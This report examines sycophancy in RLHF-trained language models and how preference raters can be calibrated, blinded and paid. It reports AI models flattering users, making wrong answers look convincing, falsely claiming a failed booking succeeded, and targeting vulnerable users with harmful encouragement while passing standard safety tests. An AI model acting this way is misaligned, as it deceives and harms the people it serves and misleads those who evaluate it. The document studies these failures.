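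The 30 to 40% figure may be an imprecise measure of agreement. The instructions that produced agreeing answers may also have made them more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap could be a preference for an encouraging style. An impression could cause that preference too, but this experiment cannot separate it from a preference for agreement. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. One asks the model for its favorite color and suggests blue, which involves no false belief. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models trained on private data, which may behave differently.

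### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed the reward used to train an update to GPT-4o, in a product that, by the company's own count, 500 million people used each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The update reached all users on April 25, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

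OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

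An added reward can have this effect even if the original one remains. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.1 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher on the thumbs-up reward. The flattering answer's total is then 0.1 higher. At β = 10, starting from an even split, its share would be 27% under the primary reward alone and 73% under both. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the weights or scores, but they show how a modest added reward can reverse the direction of training when the two answers' original scores were close.

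Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard behavior tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Several of the company's expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, although their testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the favorable signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

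The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they measured much the same reaction that the new reward was based on. The main results OpenAI looks at in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much they use the product. If training makes answers more pleasant without making them better, the ratings improve anyway. A good result therefore confirmed that the model had become more popular in the short run, but was weak evidence that users were getting better advice. The testers used a different standard. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their unease was also a feeling, but in this case it was more reliable than the A/B results.

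OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and the problem became clear within two days of the full launch. Late on Sunday, April 27, it tried to reduce the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer for an early trial phase. In its first account, OpenAI had said it was revising how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. Most of these measures improve the chance of catching a sycophantic model before launch, and only the revised use of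 feedback changes what the model learns from.

The episode is good evidence that sycophancy can increase sharply after a change in training and get through a serious review, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a test in which the company removed only the thumbs-up reward. Because that reward came from users reacting to answers in their own conversations, the incident also does not show that labels from paid raters would have had the same effect.

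### Do models also learn to make mistakes look right?

Models can also win approval they don't deserve in ways other than flattery. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training also teaches models to make wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs.

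Training raised the share of answers that people judged correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. It also made people more likely to accept a wrong answer:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (QuALITY) | Model of human judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading (QuALITY) | Model of Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
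| Programming (APPS) | The two easiest tests for each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The widely quoted increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS are the differences in the first and last rows, in percentage points. Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain them, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the trained model invented more believable evidence and kept its arguments more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

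Later work has cast serious doubt on how much these results show about normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. By their estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument that sounded right but could not check it against the text. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer either. When the critics reran the original setup, their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

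The critics then repeated the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, but restored the passages, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed close to 50%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passages thus seems to explain most of the improvement, while the drop in accuracy they had seen in the original setup also depended on other details.

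Wen's team defended the design in a reply included in the critics' LessWrong post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The team pointed out that common training software also shortens long texts, and that people with little time cannot check a long article against every answer. The second point has some merit, since many raters judge claims they cannot verify. But the original paper did not mention that the reward model lacked the passage, and it presented the setup as standard practice.

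The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remained after their corrected training were more persuasive than before. They also retested only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe flaw, and Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. The 2024 figures are therefore best read as showing what can happen when a reward favors convincing answers and cannot detect false ones. They do not show how often that happens in commercial training, where developers can give the reward model much more information to check answers against.

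### Sycophancy in current models

AI companies report that sycophancy has fallen considerably since the GPT-4o incident. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of company claims, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. On the benchmark site Wizwand, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores for OpenAI's models of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5, and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering. A companion page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, lists preliminary reductions of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

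These figures are for models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The companies' system cards, which describe pre-release testing, make more general statements about the newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, a judgment that covers far more than flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Neither statement includes a sycophancy rate to compare with the earlier figures.

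Independent tests are less encouraging. Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper describing them. But the tendency to agree with the user was one of three weaknesses that had grown stronger, Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article. Researchers in Zurich inserted small errors into 504 math problems. GPT-5, the least sycophantic model they tested, accepted the errors and worked from them in 29% of cases, and DeepSeek 3.1 did so in 70%, according to Garattoni in *IAs dizem o que o usuário quer ouvir, revelam testes*.

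Different tests can rank the same company's models in opposite orders. SYCON-Bench tests how models respond when a user keeps pressing a point. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists sycophancy rates of 53% for GPT-5.2, 34% for GPT-4o, 68% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16% for Llama 4 Scout. With about 100 cases per model, a rate near 50% is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, but that alone would not easily explain the gap between the two OpenAI models. A model may no longer praise every idea but still give in when a user insists.

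TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that in research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University, too, models that at first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, could end up repeating it after enough objections. One of the universities added that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

A model can become less sycophantic even if its preference labels are still biased, because a developer can train directly against flattery or tell the model in its system prompt to avoid it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would do both. These measures would leave the bias in the labels, and a later change in the balance of rewards could make the model more sycophantic again.

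The remaining effect may be subtle enough for a user to miss. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and asked whether it agreed. It agreed only in part. When she said in a new conversation that social media had made people lonelier, it answered "Broadly, yes" and then added qualifications. Two conversations are weak evidence, since a model can answer the same question differently by chance. But each answer would look balanced on its own, and a rater normally sees only one of them.

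## Can raters be trained and calibrated to judge rather than react?

A developer can teach raters what to judge before collecting any labels and keep checking their work afterwards, a process usually called calibration. In at least one simple task, people learned to make comparisons by a rule they were given. It is less clear that they can set aside their reaction to a flattering answer, and the common checks on raters mostly catch carelessness rather than this kind of reaction.

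### What calibration involves

Suppose raters see the two answers about the business plan with only the question "Which do you prefer?" Each rater has to decide alone whether the warm opening should count. Written guidelines settle this in advance, for instance by telling raters to choose the sounder advice and ignore the courtesy around it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *Position*. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their labels measure different things. The researchers recommend concrete criteria with examples, but they did not test whether these help.

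Practice items are pairs of answers for which the developer already knows the right choice. For example, the warm answer in a pair might contain an arithmetic error. A rater who picks it is told about the mistake, and the developer can mix similar pairs into later work to check whether the lesson lasts. Developers need to choose the items carefully, because if the correct answers are also the pleasant ones, a rater who picks whichever answer feels better will pass.

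Separate scores for correctness and tone let raters record that they liked an answer without raising its correctness score. The halo effect will probably keep this from working fully. Hosking's crowdworkers were given similar instructions and still marked more factual errors in irrelevant answers.

A developer can also ask raters to write down their reasons before they choose. Raters then have to go back to the text and find something specific, which may interrupt a first impression. But someone who already likes an answer can usually find a reason to and, like the students in Michigan, may not notice what swayed them. Reasons that another person can check, such as "this answer gets the break-even month wrong," are more useful.

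Limits on session length help keep raters from judging when they are tired or upset. Ghafouri and colleagues also advise against rushing raters, because rushed raters may rely on superficial features of the text. A developer can show a rater the same item twice, some time apart, to see whether the verdict stays the same.

### Teaching people a rule for comparing

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn to compare things by a prescribed rule. Participants worked with a simple game rather than text. They first learned the game, in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts a point or two, a coin adds one point, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants then saw pairs of short routes, mostly three moves long, and chose one from each pair.

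The researchers tried to steer these choices toward one of two rules. Under partial return, the better route collects more points along the way. Under regret, the better route is the one whose moves come closer to the best possible decisions. The rules can conflict. A driver who turns away from the destination to pick up a coin may have more points after three moves, but a driver who heads straight for the destination has made better decisions. Neither rule is the correct way to have preferences, but training algorithms assume one or the other and can learn the wrong thing from people who follow a different rule.

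The researchers tried three interventions and compared each with a control group:

| Intervention | Effect on choices: partial return | Effect on choices: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's value under the rule | Clear shift toward the rule | Clear shift toward the rule |
| Training people in the rule | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training people, then switching to a new game | Clear shift | No significant shift |
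| Changing the question | Small shift | No significant shift |

In the first experiment, with 124 participants, the researchers displayed the relevant number beside each route, and people used it without being told to. A developer could not do this, because calculating the number requires the true scores that the labels are supposed to reveal. With text, the nearest equivalent would be a fact-check or an AI model's critique beside each answer.

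Training is more practical. Ten people per group learned to calculate partial return or regret, studied a worked example, practiced with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. People who skipped the lesson finished the study in about half the time. When participants moved on to a spaceship game with different scoring, those who had learned partial return still applied it, but those who had learned regret chose much like the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the regret group reported more trouble focusing and following the rule. They also note that the control group's choices were already close to the regret rule, which left little room for improvement.

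The simplest intervention changed only the question. Nine people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Only the question about immediate outcomes made a significant difference. In a follow-up game with an element of chance, a question designed to favor a third rule significantly moved choices toward the regret rule instead. Developers therefore have to test a new question, because it may not have the effect its wording suggests.

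The researchers also trained reward functions on the labels. Labels that followed the intended rule more closely usually produced better reward functions. But training people to use the partial return rule led to worse reward functions, which the researchers attributed to a known difficulty in recovering rewards under that rule.

These groups were small and included only people who understood the game. The researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 participants in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment because those participants had failed comprehension or attention checks. A company could screen its raters the same way, but it would lose many of them.

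These results may not fully carry over to text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training of language models compares single answers, where the difference between their rules largely disappears, and they expect their approach to be most useful for tasks with many steps. The game also has a known scoring system, so an instructor can tell a learner exactly why a choice was wrong, which is much harder for advice about a failing business. And nothing in the game flatters the player. The experiments show that people can adopt a standard they are taught, but leave open whether a person who has just read praise for her own plan can keep that praise out of her judgment.

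The question-wording result is the easiest to test on text. Hosking's crowdworkers had to consider how happy they would be with each answer. A developer could show raters pairs of answers with the same content but different tones, then ask half of them that question and the other half "Which answer gives sounder advice?" If the second group preferred the warm answers less often, the wording would have reduced the effect of tone.

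### Checking raters against themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels do not record a preference, because people answer questions even when they have no opinion. They propose testing whether a rater gives the same verdict when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, or when the order of presentation changes. They also suggest comparing a rater's verdicts on different items that involve the same value.

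Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious subjects, where the same person had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases, and attributed 14 others to opinions formed on the spot, depending on what came to mind. A change of mood between ratings could produce the same pattern, and these data are not enough to separate it from the other explanations.

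A test of changes in wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI model were. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In about one case in six, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points.

Two of these pairs illustrate the difference between instability and bias. One asked how to find weaknesses in a piece of software. Although 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, the average was 48 for one wording and 49 for the other, so the individual swings canceled out. The other pair asked how to override safety systems in a nuclear reactor. There the average fell from 80 to 65 when the request no longer mentioned "ignoring alarms." Collecting more raters would fix the first problem but not the second. (Some readers may feel that the reactor requests differ in substance, and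 the researchers concede that judging two requests equivalent takes interpretation.)

In the paper, removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings were as scattered within a theme as across all subjects. The researchers removed the raters with high ratios.

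That figure shows how much the choice of raters can matter, but the figure depends on the method. An appendix describes a simulation that used panels of only five raters and a score of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, so the percentage may be based on fairly few cases. The ratio is also a questionable measure of instability, because a careful rater who distinguishes mild from serious requests about self-harm will give scattered ratings within that theme and could look inconsistent.

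The flips also don't show that the new verdicts are better. The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the labels stricter as well as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it when hiring and has to look for it in the raters' work.

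Repeating items is a fairly cheap way to check whether raters are consistent. One group of researchers suggests repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Paying raters to be careful

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why repeated items can work better than an expert's inspection. In the paper's model, a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The developer wants to estimate η.

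Comparing a rater with an expert reveals little when the answers are close in quality. If a careful rater and an expert each have a 60% chance of preferring the same answer, they will agree 52% of the time. If the rater is careful only 80% of the time, agreement falls to 51.6%, and detecting that difference would take a huge number of labels. Real datasets also contain clearer cases, but on three of the four that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would still have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater. A company that can afford that much checking might as well have the experts do the rating.

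With repeated items, the comparison is between a rater's two labels for the same pair:

P(same label twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

δ accounts for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats the same choice 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time, a gap that is much easier to detect.

The developer can then tie pay to consistency. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for passing a consistency test with pay that rises steadily with the consistency score. For each scheme, they calculated how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe raters' care directly. With n checked labels, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Going from 100 to 400 checked labels would cut the first gap to a quarter of its size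 and the second to a little under half. With a single pass mark, a careful rater can lose the whole bonus through bad luck, and the developer has to pay more to make up for that risk. The result is theoretical, and the researchers did not test either scheme on working raters.

The model assumes every careless label is chosen at random, so it doesn't account for a steady emotional bias. A rater who always picks the warmer answer would be perfectly consistent and would receive the full payment. The scheme could even encourage this bias, because "choose the friendlier one" is an easy rule to apply the same way twice.

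Checking raters against each other has a similar weakness, because a shared bias can raise their agreement. Suppose two answers are equally good, and raters who ignored tone would choose between them at random. Two such raters would agree half the time. If each rater instead has an 80% chance of picking the warmer answer, they agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A developer who relies on the agreement score would conclude that the labels had improved.

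To find a bias that raters share, the developer needs a check that does not depend on their common reaction. The developer can use practice items with known answers, as long as the wrong answer is sometimes the pleasant one. Another option is to repeat a pair with the tones swapped, so that the better advice is warm the first time and plain the second. Raters who judge the advice will choose the same advice both times, while those who follow the tone will switch.

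### Could strain change what raters prefer?

Swapping tones would reveal a rater's reaction to the text, but detecting the effect of the rater's mood or exhaustion requires information about working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained psychological strain come to favor answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them unconditionally and dwell on them at length before suggesting anything practical. Raters might bring the strain from other work, such as labeling violent material for the same contractor, or develop it while comparing answers about abuse and self-harm.

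The researchers have no direct evidence for this hypothesis, so they rely on reports of distress among content moderators and safety labelers, who often work under similar arrangements. They do not know how common such conditions are among people who compare chatbot answers, or whether strain affects their choices.

The proposal makes testable predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which companies generally keep private. The proposal also predicts that models trained on strained raters' preferences should be especially validating when users describe trauma or loneliness, and close to normal on neutral questions. On distressing prompts, they should offer more validation relative to practical suggestions. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts,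 they should be more likely to offer support than a standard refusal. Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on traumatic subjects.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe an audit that would measure these patterns with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model, only to check whether the measurements work. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for this model's newly generated comparisons, so even a strong pattern would not be evidence about tired or distressed people. Behavior alone also can't confirm the hypothesis, because a company might have made its model comforting on purpose.

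A company that randomly assigns pairs of answers to raters can use its own records to compare choices from the first and last hour of a shift, or from before and after a run of disturbing prompts. A steady drift toward answers that validate the user would support the hypothesis and give the company a reason to shorten sessions. The hypothesis would be weakened if preferences stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the guidelines.

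Such a drift could be hard to see if raters who work together also judge alike. In the earlier example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They divide the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of only 48 independent raters. With one label per rater, the typical error in measuring an even split then rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7, which is enough to hide a 3-point shift. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has directly measured it among preference raters.

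### Whose standard do calibrated raters apply?

Calibration may replace the raters' feelings with the opinions of whoever writes the guidelines. If a manager who dislikes effusive language writes the practice items, raters will learn to mark it down, even when it would help the user. The checks can also remove people whose views differ for good reasons. In PluriHarms, the raters the filter would exclude were the more permissive ones, and some may have concluded after careful thought that the requests were fairly harmless. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research that treats disagreement among raters as information. In some of that work, models that preserved individual perspectives did better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority labels.

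Leaving raters without guidance doesn't make their preferences neutral. The developer still chooses the question, and raters have to guess what "Which do you prefer?" means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. A developer who provides no written guidance still influences the labels, but nobody can inspect or criticize that influence.

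The developer can also standardize the question by writing guidelines that ask raters to judge whether the advice would work, while leaving the answer to them. For practice, the developer can use only cases with a clear right answer, such as an incorrect sum, and avoid moral disputes. For contested questions, the developer can keep the full distribution of opinion and offer an "unsure" option so that people without a view don't have to invent one.

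Checking raters against an expert or the majority penalizes anyone who disagrees, however thoughtfully. Checking whether raters give the same answer when an item is repeated is fairer to dissenters, because someone who applies an unusual view consistently will pass. Raters who are torn may still fail, since they may choose differently each time. A developer could treat their inconsistent labels as a sign that the question is difficult, and remove only raters who also fail on easy items.

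These precautions work best where raters can agree on what makes an answer good, even if they disagree about which answer is better. But if the guidelines tell raters to ignore kindness, even perfectly calibrated raters will give no credit for kind words that might have kept the woman with the business plan reading.

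## What should be hidden from raters, and who should the raters be?

In calibration, a developer asks raters to disregard things they have already read. The developer can also hide some of those things, since a rater who does not know which company made a model cannot favor that company. Model names are easy to hide, but the user's opinion and the tone of an answer are harder because a rater often needs them to tell which answer is better.

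### The name of the model

In the standard procedure, one model writes both answers, so there is no name to hide. Hiding names matters when a developer compares its model with a competitor's, mixes in answers written by people, or trains on votes from a public website.

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any request, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or chooses "tie" or "both are bad." Visitors who can't decide can keep chatting with both models until they can. A model can also reveal its identity in conversation, so the operators filter out conversations that contain words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic." A regular visitor might still recognize a model by its style, which no keyword filter would catch.

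An experiment on emotional support gives some idea of how much a source label can matter. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person later received a reply written by either Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, or another participant. The researchers varied the source label independently of who wrote the reply, so some labels were false.

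These figures come from the course page *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, which reruns the analysis on the study's data. The 456 people who finished the study rated how heard they felt on a seven-point scale, with items such as "This response makes me feel understood." Replies labeled as human averaged 5.81 and replies labeled as AI 5.13, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The true source had the opposite effect, with replies from Bing Chat averaging 5.74 and replies from people 5.17. People also thought the reply summarized their own words less accurately when it was labeled as AI (5.44, against 5.75 with a human label), which looks like another halo effect.

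According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, participants also reported unease when they learned that an empathetic reply came from an AI. This is at least some evidence that a feeling accompanied the lower ratings. The drop in ratings was smaller among people with a more positive view of AI.

The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount whoever had written the reply. If both answers in a comparison carry the label, the effect cancels out. But if Bing Chat's reply is labeled as AI and the other as human, the label's 0.68-point penalty more than offsets the 0.57 points by which Bing Chat's replies were better. A reward model trained on those ratings would not learn the real difference between the replies.

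Other experiments found smaller effects, and they did not all point the same way:

- In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice with an AI label as less empathic and less reliable than advice with a human label, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand.
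- In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers judging literary style chose an AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when its label was correct and 61.5% when the label falsely named a human author.
- Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans and found what the title says.

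A label may therefore change people's ratings of a text more than it changes the text's effect on their opinions, though these experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Labels can also affect whether people notice mistakes. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, gave 505 people comments that contained logical fallacies. Participants were more likely to fall for a fallacy if the comment was labeled as written by a person, with or without help from AI. A developer who compares model answers with human-written ones has good reason to remove the labels, which takes almost no effort.

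### The order of the answers

A rater has to read one answer before the other, so a developer cannot hide the order and can only randomize it. Suppose that in one comparison out of ten, raters pick the left answer without comparing the two. If a new model's answers always appear on the left and are as good as the old model's, they will win 55% of the time. That is a reward lead of 0.20, larger than the 0.12 from the 53 to 47 split in the business plan example. Randomizing the order brings the win rate back to 50%, because each careless vote is then equally likely to go to either model.

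Shuffling the answers does not remove the effect of seeing them together. A plain answer may seem colder next to a warm one, whichever comes first. The developer could avoid the contrast by showing each rater only one answer and asking for a score. But a cheerful rater's goodwill would then raise the score, instead of cancelling out as it does when the rater compares two answers.

### The user's opinion

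If a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can, a developer could show raters only the question and the two answers, then attach their labels to the full prompt, including the guess. Raters could not reward an answer for agreeing with a guess they never saw. The reward model would learn from many such labels that the user's guess doesn't affect which answer is better.

Whether hiding the user's belief from raters works depends on why they favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may choose the reply that feels more supportive of the user, even if they do not share the user's belief. Hiding the belief should prevent that. They also suggest that raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. A rater who thinks that muscle turns into fat will favor the wrong answer whether or not they see the user's guess, so a reference work would help them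 more than hiding the guess.

Opinions are also hard to cut out of a prompt. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" The opinion is part of the question, so a neutral version would be a different question. The answers can reveal the opinion too, for instance by opening with "You're right that…"

Sometimes an answer has to address the user's opinion. If the woman with the meal-delivery plan believes that $500 of advertising will bring her 400 customers, the most useful thing an answer can do is tell her that it won't. A rater who hasn't seen her estimate might think the correction is off topic. Hiding opinions therefore suits factual questions that make sense without them, but not personal advice.

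A developer could measure how much the user's opinion sways raters before deciding whether to hide it. One group of raters would see each pair of answers with the user's opinion, and another group would see the same pair without it. If the answer that agrees with the user won 55% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second, showing the opinion would have raised that answer's win rate by ten percentage points.

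### The tone of the answer

To hide tone, a developer could have a language model rewrite both answers in the same neutral style. The developer would instruct the model to keep every claim, figure and recommendation, and to drop greetings, praise, apologies and exclamation marks. Raters would compare the rewrites, and their choice would become the label for the originals. This is a proposal, and what follows is reasoning about how it would probably work.

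Rewriting the answers before raters see them should work well in the business plan example. Both answers give the same advice, so their rewrites would be nearly identical, raters would split evenly, and the 0.12 reward lead for warmth would disappear. Rewriting would keep raters from seeing the original tone, whereas Chatbot Arena's operators apply statistical corrections after the vote.

One weakness is that the rewriting model may change the content. It could turn a muddled explanation into a clear one, and the original would then get credit for the clarity. It could also treat expressions of doubt as a matter of style and delete them. But "I'm not certain of this figure" gives the reader information, and in Hosking's experiment the hesitant answers contained fewer factual errors than the assertive ones. If the rewriting model removes "What a brilliant plan" as a courtesy when the plan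 is bad, raters may approve the answer for its otherwise sound advice, and training will reward the false praise too. The developer would have to check a sample of rewrites against the originals, claim by claim.

The other weakness is that nobody judges the tone of the original. An answer that called the woman a fool for not budgeting would score as well as a considerate one with the same advice. A developer who cares about the difference would need to collect a separate rating for tone and decide openly how much it should count.

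Rewriting the answers that raters see could still let warmth affect the reward. Suppose the more capable of two models is also the warmer one. Its answers win because their content is better, but a reward model that reads the originals can still learn that warm answers win. The developer could prevent this by training the reward model on the rewrites instead, but then every answer the policy wrote during training would need rewriting before it could be scored, which would add considerably to the cost.

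### Should people rate answers to their own questions?

A developer can choose raters whom the text does not concern instead of hiding parts of it. One reason to do so is a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that labels are more biased when the rater also wrote the prompt. Their reasoning is more about belief than vanity. People who write a misconception into a prompt usually believe it, so as raters they have a reason to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Only some independent raters will share the misconception, and the rest have no such reason to prefer that answer.

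They did not test the conjecture. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF on invalid moral claims fits it, but those datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. A proper test would take one set of prompts and answer pairs, collect labels from the people who wrote the prompts and from independent raters, and train a separate reward model on each set of labels. If the conjecture is right, the model trained on the prompt writers' labels will score agreement with false beliefs higher than the other model does.

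### What can happen when users supply the reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied an extreme version of the problem with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round the model held a large number of short conversations, another language model playing the user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings before starting the next round. They used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and in each kind the model learned a different way to please:

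| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge, such as drug use, to a therapy chatbot | Encourage the urge |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

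The original model did almost none of this in most of the situations, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under the same training.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded the harmful behavior, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users had descriptions that suggested independence and did not reward harmful encouragement, but a minority had descriptions that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot and did reward it. When this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to behave properly with everyone else.

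The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why such a small share is enough. The best answer to a given prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, so what other users like is irrelevant once the model can tell them apart. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users would prefer the encouraging answer, but only 5% of other people would. If the model has no clue about who will judge its answer, the encouraging answer wins 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7% of comparisons, and training pushes the model away from it. If the prompt reveals that the user is vulnerable, the answer wins 90% of the time and training pushes the model toward it. (The percentages are invented.)

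Williams and colleagues draw the same distinction between users and paid raters. A model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters on average. When users do the rating, their messages give the model information about the person who will judge it. This is a strong argument for independent raters, even if they are as easy to flatter as anyone else.

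In one of the two remedies they tried, the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the added safety data, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on those tests.

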